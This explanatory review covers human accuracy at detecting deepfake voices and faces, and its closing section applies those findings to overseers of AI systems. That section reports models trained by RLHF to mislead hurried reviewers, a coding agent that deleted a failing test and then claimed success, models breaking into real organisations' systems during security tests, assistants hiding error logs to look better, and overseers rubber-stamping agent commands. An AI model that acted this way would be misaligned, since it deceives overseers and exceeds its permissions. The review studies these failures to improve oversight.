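In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, by Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), 172 participants aged 18 to 30 judged 40 voices and 40 faces. The voice samples averaged 2.75 seconds and played only once, and each face appeared for 2.75 seconds to match. Half the voices were genuine readings of sentences from a standard text, and half were ElevenLabs clones of other speakers reading from it. The voice samples came from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025). Listeners in that earlier study consistently leaned towards calling the clones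 human.

Participants correctly judged 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices. Their average d′ was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. In both tasks they leaned slightly towards answering "genuine", with a c of 0.24 for faces and 0.07 for voices. (Ivory and colleagues treat the human voice or face as the signal, so their published values of c have the opposite sign.) People who did well with faces were hardly more likely to do well with voices, as scores on one task explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on the other. The faces came from a different generator than the voices and may have been easier fakes, so these results don't show that voices are always harder.

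Confidence was even less help with voices than with faces. Ivory and colleagues measured how well each person's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, yet people were slightly more confident about voices (3.79 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for faces). Average confidence was slightly higher when people were right about a voice (3.83) than when they were wrong (3.74). Because the 0.48 score suggests the opposite, it is safer to call confidence about voices nearly useless than misleading.

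People have done better in an online listening game. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 answers from 1,768 players, who could replay each clip as often as they liked and learned the right answer after every round. The fakes came from 138 speech systems, many older or less polished than ElevenLabs.

| Experiment | Listening conditions | Fakes called fake | Genuine voices called fake | d′ |
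|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory and colleagues | One play, 2.75 seconds on average | 51.4% | 43.5% | 0.20 |
| Barrington and colleagues | About 5 seconds on average | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.72 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | Unlimited replays, feedback | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.65 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | Unlimited replays, feedback | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |

Müller and Choong compare these results with those from a 2021 version of the game. Players caught almost as many fakes as before (71.2%, down from 72.9%) but were right about only 64.1% of genuine clips, down from 72.7%. They conclude that people have become more sceptical of real speech without getting worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

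The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. If listeners had become more suspicious but kept their 2021 sensitivity, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes at the 2026 false alarm rate. Instead, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so listeners were worse at telling fake recordings from genuine ones. The genuine recordings also came from different collections in the two years, so some of the new ones may have sounded less natural.

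*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that a large share of earlier experiments found accuracy between 60% and 80%. The lowest figure it cites is 16%, for recordings that mix genuine and fake speech. An impersonator who splices a few fake words into a real recording might therefore be especially hard to catch.

### Whether more time would help

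In an experiment by Ivory and colleagues, participants beat chance with less than three seconds of evidence. The researchers suggest that extended exposure may therefore not improve detection much. But beating chance doesn't show how much longer exposure would help, and the experiment could not measure this because every participant had the same exposure.

The randomised evidence on pictures counts against a strong version of the suggestion. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on generated images kept rising up to twenty seconds, though more slowly after the first five. At 2.75 seconds, viewers would probably have had much of the benefit, but not all. Ivory and colleagues' portraits had fewer places to search than Kamali and colleagues' scenes, so the remaining gain might have been smaller.

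A longer voice recording may help listeners when replaying a short one would not, because it can include cues, such as a breath, that are missing from a three-second clip. In the first two rows of the table, d′ was higher for the longer clips (0.72 versus 0.20), and both experiments used ElevenLabs' instant cloning. However, the experiments also used different speakers, recordings and material, so clip length may not explain the difference.

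In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners judged longer clips more accurately, but the longer clips were often unscripted answers to questions, which people also judged more accurately than scripted sentences. The researchers then tried to separate the effects of length and scripting by playing 25 new clips, including longer scripted ones and shorter unscripted ones, to 30 more listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted clips and 83% for clips that combined scripted and unscripted speech. Listeners again judged longer clips more accurately, but when the researchers analysed length and scripting together, neither had a reliable effect of its own.

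The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This is sensible, but the evidence is indirect. There were six recordings that every listener in the main experiment judged correctly. All six were genuine, five were unscripted, and they contained hesitations, mouth clicks and background noise. The unscripted clones, by contrast, were generated from transcripts. If a fraudster speaks live and software changes only the voice, the fraudster's hesitations may remain and make the fake sound more natural.

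Another obstacle may be that listeners can't use what they hear to identify fakes. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their ability to tell it from real speech. Extra listening without better guidance might also fail to improve detection.

### Telephone lines and background noise

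The best listening experiment on poor-quality audio uses older synthetic voices. Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, analysed the answers of 165 people who heard genuine speech and three synthetic voices under four conditions: clean audio, a simulated mobile call, a Zoom call with missing sound, and a noisy restaurant. Listeners could replay the samples but were right only 56% of the time overall.

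In clean audio, listeners judged the two weaker synthetic voices to be human about 20% of the time and genuine speech to be human about 80% of the time. Restaurant noise raised these figures to roughly 45% and 90%. Sensitivity (d′) fell only from about 1.7 to 1.4, but the response criterion (c) moved from zero to about 0.6, a strong bias towards answering "genuine". Listeners may have attributed the synthesiser's flaws to the noise.

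In the simulated mobile call, the weaker voices also passed as human about 45% of the time. The broken Zoom audio made even genuine speech sound synthetic, and the typical listener judged fewer than half the clips in any category to be human. Poor audio can therefore make people more trusting or more suspicious, depending on the type of distortion. Terblanche and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people were worse at detecting fakes after the researchers halved the audio's frequency range.

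Narrow bandwidth can also make detection software fail. *SONAR* (2025) describes a voice detector whose error rate rose from about 6% to about 50%, the level of guessing, as the researchers reduced the audio from 16,000 samples a second to 4,000. An ordinary telephone line carries about 8,000 samples a second. Retraining the detector on equally narrow audio restored most of its accuracy, so the reduced audio still contained much of the evidence.

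In Terblanche and colleagues' experiment, listeners judged the best synthetic voice to be human about 80% of the time even in clean audio, the same rate as for genuine speech. Better audio quality would therefore not have helped them detect it.

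## Rare fakes, divided attention and misplaced confidence

To detect a fake from a flaw, a person has to notice the flaw and decide that it matters. Their criterion is how much oddness they tolerate before calling a recording fake, and much of what affects it is outside the recording. People tend to tolerate more when they have learned that fakes are rare, when they aren't thinking about fakes, or when a wrong accusation would have bad consequences for them.

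### Where to draw the line

A checker who wants to keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible should say "fake" whenever the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds this value:

β = (share of genuine calls / share of fake calls) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is

c = ln β / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal numbers and equal costs, β is 1 and the best c is zero. If one call in 1,000 is fake and the costs are still equal, β is 999. A checker with a d′ of 1.3 should then set c at about 5.3, which in practice means calling everyone genuine. They would never catch an impersonator, but they would be right 99.9% of the time.

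The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm, and the balance may differ between an employee and an employer. Suppose an impersonator would take $500,000 from a company, while a needless check wastes $20 of staff time. β drops to 0.04, and the company should want a check on nearly every call. Now suppose that for the clerk, being fooled is only 20 times as bad as offending the chief executive. The clerk's β is about 50, so even with the same evidence as the company and the same ability to read it, the clerk does best by letting almost everyone through.

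Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that calling someone a liar can damage the accuser's reputation, particularly if the accuser is wrong, and that proof often takes time and outside information. Wrong accusations are common when fakes are rare. If one call in 1,000 is fake, a checker who catches 70% of fakes and mistakes 20% of genuine calls for fakes would wrongly accuse about 285 honest callers for every impersonator caught, and few clerks would keep making accusations for long at that error rate.

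### Four poor viewing conditions against one baseline

In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) changed one viewing condition at a time and compared each with the same baseline. They used silent 12-second clips from a 2019 collection, each 360 pixels square and showing one face. They removed fakes with glaring errors and fakes that looked the same as the original face.

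In the baseline condition, online participants judged 50 genuine and 50 fake clips with no time limit and learned after each answer whether it was right. The published sample sizes conflict, but the test statistics imply about 90 people in each condition. The last column of the table gives the fall in the hit rate in standard deviations, which show how large the fall is relative to the differences between participants.

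| Condition | Change from baseline | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Fall in hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 73.3% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 | – |
| Low prevalence | 20% of clips fake instead of 50% | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 | 1.43 |
| Brief presentation | Clip disappears after 2 seconds | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Divided attention | Count the odd digits in a string of nine, shown on the video at 0.45-second intervals | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
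| Low video quality | Heavy compression (a setting of 40, where 23 to 28 is acceptable) | 65.5% | 40% | about 0.7 | −0.08 | 0.72 |

(The d′ for low video quality comes from the two rates. The published appendix prints 4.57, which cannot be right.)

Making fakes rare reduced the hit rate most, but it did so by making participants less willing to answer "fake" (a shift in criterion), with no reliable effect on sensitivity (d′). Compression cut d′ by about half without reliably changing the criterion. Brief viewing and a distracting task each cut d′ by about a fifth, and brief viewing also made participants slightly more willing to answer "real".

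When 20% of clips are fake and both kinds of error count equally, the formula gives a best c of about 1.2 for these participants, so they shifted less than half as far as they needed to for the most correct answers. They were right about 78% of the time, whereas calling every clip real would have been right 80% of the time.

The two-second limit was fairly mild, because the median baseline participant took only 2.8 seconds to answer. A much shorter look would probably cause a larger loss.

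Josephs and colleagues also found that the majority verdict was right for 84% of clips at baseline and for 80% to 82% when people had a short look or a distracting task, but for only 72% when the videos were heavily compressed. This roughly fits the distinction between resource limits and data limits. Different hurried people miss different things, so a crowd can make up for individual lapses, but compression removes the same evidence for everyone.

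### Making the artefacts bigger

Josephs and colleagues also tested software that predicts where people would notice artefacts in a fake and exaggerates the motion there, so that the face ripples and warps. New participants judged these "Deepfake Caricatures" alongside unaltered genuine clips. They caught 95% of the fakes at baseline and 93% to 95% in each poor condition, with false alarm rates of 2% to 8%.

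The researchers distorted every fake and no genuine clip, so the experiment measured how easily people see the distortion when the detection software makes no mistakes. A real detector would miss some fakes and distort some genuine clips.

Even a perfect signal did not always persuade people. In a second experiment, 298 participants judged a video, then saw either a written verdict or a caricature, both always correct, and could change their answer. The caricatures persuaded people more often than the text did, but participants who saw them still got only 64.4% of the fakes right in their final answers. In the first experiment, participants would soon have learned from feedback that a warped face meant a fake. In the second, they received no feedback and had already committed to an answer. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it, whether or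 not they were good at the task.

Josephs and colleagues never combined the poor conditions, although an everyday call may be short, blurry and distracting all at once, and is very unlikely to be fake. If the losses in d′ from a brief look, a distracting task and compression simply added up, d′ would fall to about 0.2. If the shifts in c added up too, people would judge roughly 30% of fakes and 25% of genuine clips to be fake. The true result could be better or worse. For instance, compression removes detail that a longer look might otherwise reveal, so those two losses may overlap. The fakes were also silent face manipulations from 2019, and comparable tests with the generators of 2026 appear to be lacking.

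### Why people miss rare targets

In visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in a suitcase X-ray or a tumour in a scan, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials and one where they appeared in about half. When targets were rare, observers leaned towards "nothing there" by an extra 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower.

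A leading explanation is that when targets are rare, observers demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner. A clerk on a video call who has never seen a fake may therefore stop looking before finding the flaw.

People comparing faces also miss more impostors when impostors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, in which participants missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only one pair in ten was. Papesh and colleagues tried telling participants to think carefully and letting them reconsider their answers, but the errors persisted.

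Feedback seems to matter a great deal. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies where participants learned after every trial whether they were right, presumably because this feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) varied both rarity and feedback while students compared faces with ID cards. When the photographs were at least six months apart, rarity shifted the criterion only if students received feedback. With selfies taken at least a year before the comparison photograph, rarity shifted it even without feedback. Rarity also lowered sensitivity, unlike in most search experiments. But each combination of rarity and feedback had only about nine students, so the details are uncertain.

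### When rarity seems to make no difference

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict all this. The researchers showed 1,006 people 20 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as text, sound, silent video or video with sound. For some participants 20% of the speeches were fabricated, and for others 80%. The researchers did not disclose the proportion or give feedback until the end. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

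The criterion did move, though, in an unexpected direction. People who saw mostly fakes said "fake" less readily than people who saw few. They were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones. Groh and colleagues suggest that people hold back because they don't expect so many fakes. Other experiments without feedback have found a similar reversal, in which people start to count milder cases as the thing they are looking for becomes scarce.

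Josephs and colleagues' results therefore conflict with Groh and colleagues' less than they seem to. Neither experiment found that rarity reliably changed people's ability to tell fake from real. The experiments differ in how rarity affected the criterion, meaning how readily people called a clip fake. The most likely explanation is that Josephs and colleagues gave feedback after every clip while Groh and colleagues gave none, although the experiments also used different kinds of fakes and different speakers.

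People who check callers for a living fall somewhere in between. They get little feedback, and they are more likely to hear about honest people they rejected than impostors they accepted. Weatherford and colleagues observe that a screener who rejects an honest person finds out when that person produces other identification, whereas an impostor who gets through leaves. An accountant who challenges the real chief executive will hear about it at once, but may not hear about a successful fraud for weeks. Years of genuine calls have also taught the accountant to expect real callers, and experiments with 20% fakes don't reproduce that expectation.

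### People who are not looking for a fake

Most experiments tell participants to look for fakes, but someone on an ordinary call may never consider that the caller could be fake. This is the best reason to think that laboratory figures overstate how well people detect impersonation in practice.

According to the psychologist Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest because lies are rare and come mostly from a few prolific liars. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists the triggers that can break this assumption, such as an inconsistency, a hidden motive or a warning from a third party. Levine (2021) explains in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without a trigger, people are right about honest messages and wrong about lies, however good or bad the lies are.

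People still lean towards belief when researchers ask them directly about lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people, who recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. If lies are treated as fakes, these rates give a d′ of 0.2 and a c of 0.18. Street's rival explanation is that people have no fixed default but make an informed guess from the context when the speaker's behaviour gives little evidence. If so, a context that suggests fraud should make people lean towards disbelief.

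Some evidence suggests that people lean towards disbelief when judging online media. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites an analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods. A call from a familiar colleague is probably more like ordinary conversation than a news feed, so people may still lean towards believing it.

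A few experiments have not warned participants that they might see a fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people in Britain five videos of the actor Tom Cruise. In one group all five were genuine, and in another the fourth was a well-made deepfake. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos said yes, as did 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake. The deepfake raised no additional suspicion, but this was only one fake, made by a visual effects artist, and the question was vague.

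Lewis and colleagues told a third group that at least one of the videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the fake and nothing else, close to the 20% expected from guessing, partly because nearly half of the group picked more than one video. Among those who picked just one, about 40% chose correctly, so the warned viewers had some ability to spot the fake.

Groh and colleagues' last experiment gives a better estimate of how much detection falls when people aren't asked about authenticity. The researchers asked 200 people to write down what came to mind after each clip, without mentioning authenticity. People voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. In another of their experiments, which asked directly about authenticity, participants caught 72% of fakes of the same type and called 14% of the real speeches fake. These rates imply that, without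 the question, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.7 to 1.1 and the criterion (c) rose from about 0.25 to 1.0. Most of the drop in the hit rate therefore came from the change in criterion. Some people may also have had doubts but written about politics instead.

With sound alone, unprompted suspicion was even lower, at 13.0% for synthetic speech and 8.6% for real speech. These participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item, so they had more than a brief exposure to it.

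A physical fake produced a similar pattern at close range. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020), 54 museum visitors checked the passport of a man who sat two metres away in a silicone mask. When the researchers asked if there was any reason not to let him into the country, 13% mentioned a mask. Another 11% picked disguise from a list of possible concerns. Visitors more often doubted the purpose of his trip or wanted his luggage searched for drugs. After the researchers told them that he wore a mask half the time, 90% said he was wearing one. No visitor saw him without the mask, so it is unclear how many would have said the same of his real face.

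A warning may not solve the problem. Groh and colleagues showed some people an obvious deepfake before the other clips. This raised their suspicion of real clips by 6.3 points and of fakes by 7.4 points, although the second increase could be due to chance. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) likewise notes that warnings may make people reject more authentic clips without helping them spot fakes. But the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* cites an experiment in which telling people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their judgements. A warning probably helps most when the fake has a flaw that people would see if they looked for it.

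### When confidence helps

Someone who feels 80% sure of every answer and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated. But their confidence doesn't help them decide which answers to check again, because it is the same for right and wrong ones. To help with that, it would have to be stronger when they are right.

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in one of Groh and colleagues' experiments, where 302 people watched videos of politicians with sound and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Ivory and colleagues found it nearly useless when people heard clips of strangers' voices that averaged less than three seconds. Perhaps confidence stops tracking accuracy when the evidence is limited, but the two experiments also differed in the speakers, the fakes and whether people could see a face.

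A good fake should produce confident mistakes, since someone who misses the flaw will think the video is real. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, had 195 young adults judge two real and two fake videos of public figures. Participants correctly judged 79% of the real videos and 72% of the fakes, but their average confidence was nearly the same (3.57 and 3.56 out of 5). Chen and Goh also report a wider gap between confidence and accuracy for fakes, but this measure is crude because each person judged only two videos of each kind, and it may largely reflect the difference in accuracy.

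People's general opinion of their own skill is no better a guide. It did not predict who found the Tom Cruise deepfake or who did well in Postiglione and colleagues' experiment.

There is only poor evidence on whether people notice that a glimpse was too short or too blurred. Josephs and colleagues did not ask for confidence ratings in their test of viewing conditions. Researchers could test this directly by randomly varying viewing time and compression, asking for confidence ratings and allowing the answer "cannot tell". If people know when they have seen too little, their confidence should fall along with their accuracy, and they should choose "cannot tell" more often.

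The baseline condition suggests that people may not know when they have seen enough of a clip to judge it. Participants could watch all 12 seconds of each clip, but they gave half of their answers within 2.8 seconds, and more than a quarter of all their answers were wrong. They may have felt that they had seen enough, or they may just have wanted to finish a long online task.

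## Whether reviewers of AI outputs meet the same limits

An overseer is a person who must approve, reject or grade what an AI system has produced or done. Overseers include programmers who decide whether a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software largely on its own) may run its next command, paid raters who score chatbot answers, and auditors who read a company's safety report. Like the clerk on a video call, they often have little time and see only part of the evidence. But text and code are not faces, and the findings about fakes apply to overseers only so far as four premises hold:

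Premise 1: Review time acts like exposure time, so overseers miss more faults when they have less of it.

Premise 2: Summaries, samples and truncated logs act like low resolution, removing the signs of a fault but leaving the general impression.

Premise 3: Expertise acts like familiarity, so someone who knows the subject can judge from evidence that is too thin for others.

Premise 4: Some faults leave no trace in what the overseer sees.

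Too little review time would be a resource limit, and a fault that leaves no trace would be a data limit. For a reviewer, rejecting a faulty output is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm.

### Pictures designed to exploit a short look

Small, calculated changes to a picture can make a computer vision system mistake one object for another. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes also affect people who see the picture only briefly, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They calculated the changes using ten image-recognition networks, each with an added first stage that blurred the parts of the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 ms, followed immediately by a series of masks. Participants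 chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

Any change to a picture might reduce accuracy just by making it messier. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned some of the calculated patterns upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of mess almost the same. They also showed people some pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks were more likely to classify it as a dog, to test whether the pattern influenced which answer people chose.

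The altered pictures influenced people's answers. The changes were visible, but the researchers kept them small enough that a viewer with no time limit would still see a cat as a cat. The pictures therefore still contained the evidence for the right answer, but the participants had too little time to use it.

No overseer reviews an output in 70 ms, so this experiment is of little use for deciding how long a review should take. It is more relevant to how faults get past people. Elsayed and colleagues designed the changes to fool machines, but they also fooled hurried people. The way developers train language models can accidentally have a similar effect.

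### Training a model on people's approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's outputs, and researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the people tended to overlook a certain kind of mistake, this training doesn't reward the language model for avoiding it, and may reward it for making its mistakes look more like correct work.

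Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on reviewers working under a time limit. In one task, 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

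The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. A reviewer with three minutes could read about a fifth of a passage and had to choose which parts.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | Judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
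| Reading, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' answers, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first reading test, reviewers were wrong more than half the time.

These figures could reflect a greater willingness to approve, a weaker ability to tell right from wrong, or both. The programming results point to a weaker ability. Approval rose by 14.3 points and the share of wrong judgements by 14.4. About as many programs were correct as before, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have been of incorrect programs, while reviewers rejected about as many correct ones as before. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, the fall in the hit rate from 70% to 52% means that d′ fell by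 about 0.5, a little less than the loss from heavy video compression in Josephs and colleagues' experiment. In the first reading test, wrong judgements rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6, so reviewers must also have rejected more correct answers.

After RLHF, the outputs were harder to judge, although reviewers put in at least as much effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds rather than 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more coherent and persuasive, and its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the reviewers' quick tests. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead of for looking correct, its wrong outputs misled people far less.

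Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so the experiment is weaker evidence for Premise 1 than it might seem. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit, which suggests that more time would help. But the first reward model in the table learned from judgements people also made without a time limit, and training with it still made reviewers accept more wrong answers, so hurried feedback can't be the whole cause. A reward model that copies careful judgement imperfectly can also score wrong answers highly, and training can then make those answers more common.

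High confidence did not protect reviewers from mistakes either. After RLHF, reviewers said they were 100% confident in more of the wrong answers to reading questions. On the programming task, most of the increase was at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that code can hide mistakes. The payment scheme discouraged reviewers from answering "50%", so these figures are only a rough guide to how sure they were.

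The models had about 7 billion parameters and were small even in 2024. Today's models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their mistakes may be harder to find, so it isn't clear whether someone reviewing a current model's outputs would do better or worse.

### Approving an agent's next command

Approving a permission request is closer to judging from a glimpse than a ten-minute code review is. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default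 in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The approval rate combines hits and false alarms, and when dangerous commands are rare, it depends almost entirely on decisions about safe ones. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, researchers have to plant some among the commands being reviewed.

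Anthropic evaluated 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the company was measuring. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The published results don't include how often the testers refused safe commands, so d′ and c can't be calculated properly. If their false alarm rate was the same as the 3% of requests that real users reject, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5. That d′ is close to what people achieved with the generated videos in *DF26*, but the criterion is far more lenient than in any of the deepfake experiments, where people knew they were looking for fakes. On this rough estimate, the testers missed dangerous commands mainly because they were so ready to approve, a habit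 the low-prevalence effect would encourage.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Detection of impostors fell in a similar way during the student ID experiment, mostly because the criterion shifted. The testers' criterion may have shifted too. Alternatively, people who click quickly may get through more requests, so a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth may have been careless from the start. Only planting the command at a random point would rule this out, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

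The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad would happen in a test environment. Developers whose own files are at risk might check more carefully. But a quarter of real users' interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

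Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than permission requests. They may well do so, since a plan comes once per task and a permission request may come dozens of times. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, and a user can dislike a plan that contains no fault.

The figures come from a company explaining why it now lets software approve most commands. Its automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the check had allowed. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about the security of coding agents, agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe. But he wants independent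 confirmation of the company's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Even so, the study varied how many requests a tester had already seen, not how long they had to read the dangerous one. A clearly dangerous command takes seconds to read, so the testers probably lacked attention more than time. The study is therefore better evidence that tired or inattentive overseers miss faults than that hurried ones do. An experiment on review time would give overseers the same outputs with randomly assigned time limits, as Kamali and colleagues did with pictures.

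### Summaries and samples

Premise 2 compares a summary with a blurred picture. Blur removes small details, but what a summary omits depends on its writer, and a coding agent usually writes the summary of its own finished work.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for misleading summaries and similar behaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious cases of exaggerated success in about 2% of them. In one case, a user asked the agent to convert a set of tests to a new format, and the agent deleted a test that kept failing. The agent mentioned the deletion in its recorded reasoning, but in its final summary it told the user that the tests were converted and put a green tick beside the claim.

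The summary left out the information needed to discover the missing test, so someone who read only the summary could not find the fault, however long they looked. Someone with the full record needed only enough time to reach the sentence that revealed it. In this respect, reviewers of AI outputs do meet the same limits as people checking for impersonation, since a small video tile hides a seam in a fake video in the same way.

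Agent summaries and compressed video lose information in different ways. A video encoder discards fine detail in the same way whether or not the speaker is genuine. But an agent that has failed at something has more to leave out than one that has succeeded, so the omissions depend on whether it succeeded, which is what the overseer wants to know. A summary is therefore more like a video call in which the caller controls the picture quality. The omissions can cause problems even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

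Unlike blur, which removes some detail from everything, a sample preserves every detail of a few items and leaves out the rest. Whether it contains the fault depends on its size and how it was chosen. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August.

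The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The earlier search had covered only about 0.03% as many transcripts as this one. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of that size would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any of the four. The earlier search found three because the company had a good idea of where to look. It missed the fourth because that idea was incomplete, and reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have found it.

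### An evaluator who cannot see the error

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when an AI system is trained on the judgements of people who see only part of what happened. One of its examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

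Suppose leaving the computer untouched is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5. An evaluator compares two failed attempts. The first log contains an error message, but the second doesn't because the assistant sent the message somewhere the evaluator doesn't see.

The first attempt gets its true value of −5. The second log is ambiguous, because it would look the same if the assistant had done nothing. Say the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing happened and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The apparent value of the second attempt is then:

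0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1

The evaluator prefers the second attempt, which hid its failure, although both attempts did the same damage. In the standard model of such choices, the probability of this preference is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in apparent value and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking option. If d is 4 and β is 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure 98% of the time. RLHF then makes the assistant more likely to hide its errors.

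Suspicion reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure, the silent log scores −4.5, which is still better than the −5 for an honest error message. As long as the evaluator gives the innocent explanation any chance, the assistant scores worse with an honest error message than with a silent log.

Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result for cases where the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If RLHF then leads to behaviour that isn't the best available, that behaviour must have at least one of two faults. Under deceptive inflation, the system's work looks better than it is. Under overjustification, the system gives up some real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. The proof assumes that evaluators reason consistently from what they see and believe,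 and real people may do worse.

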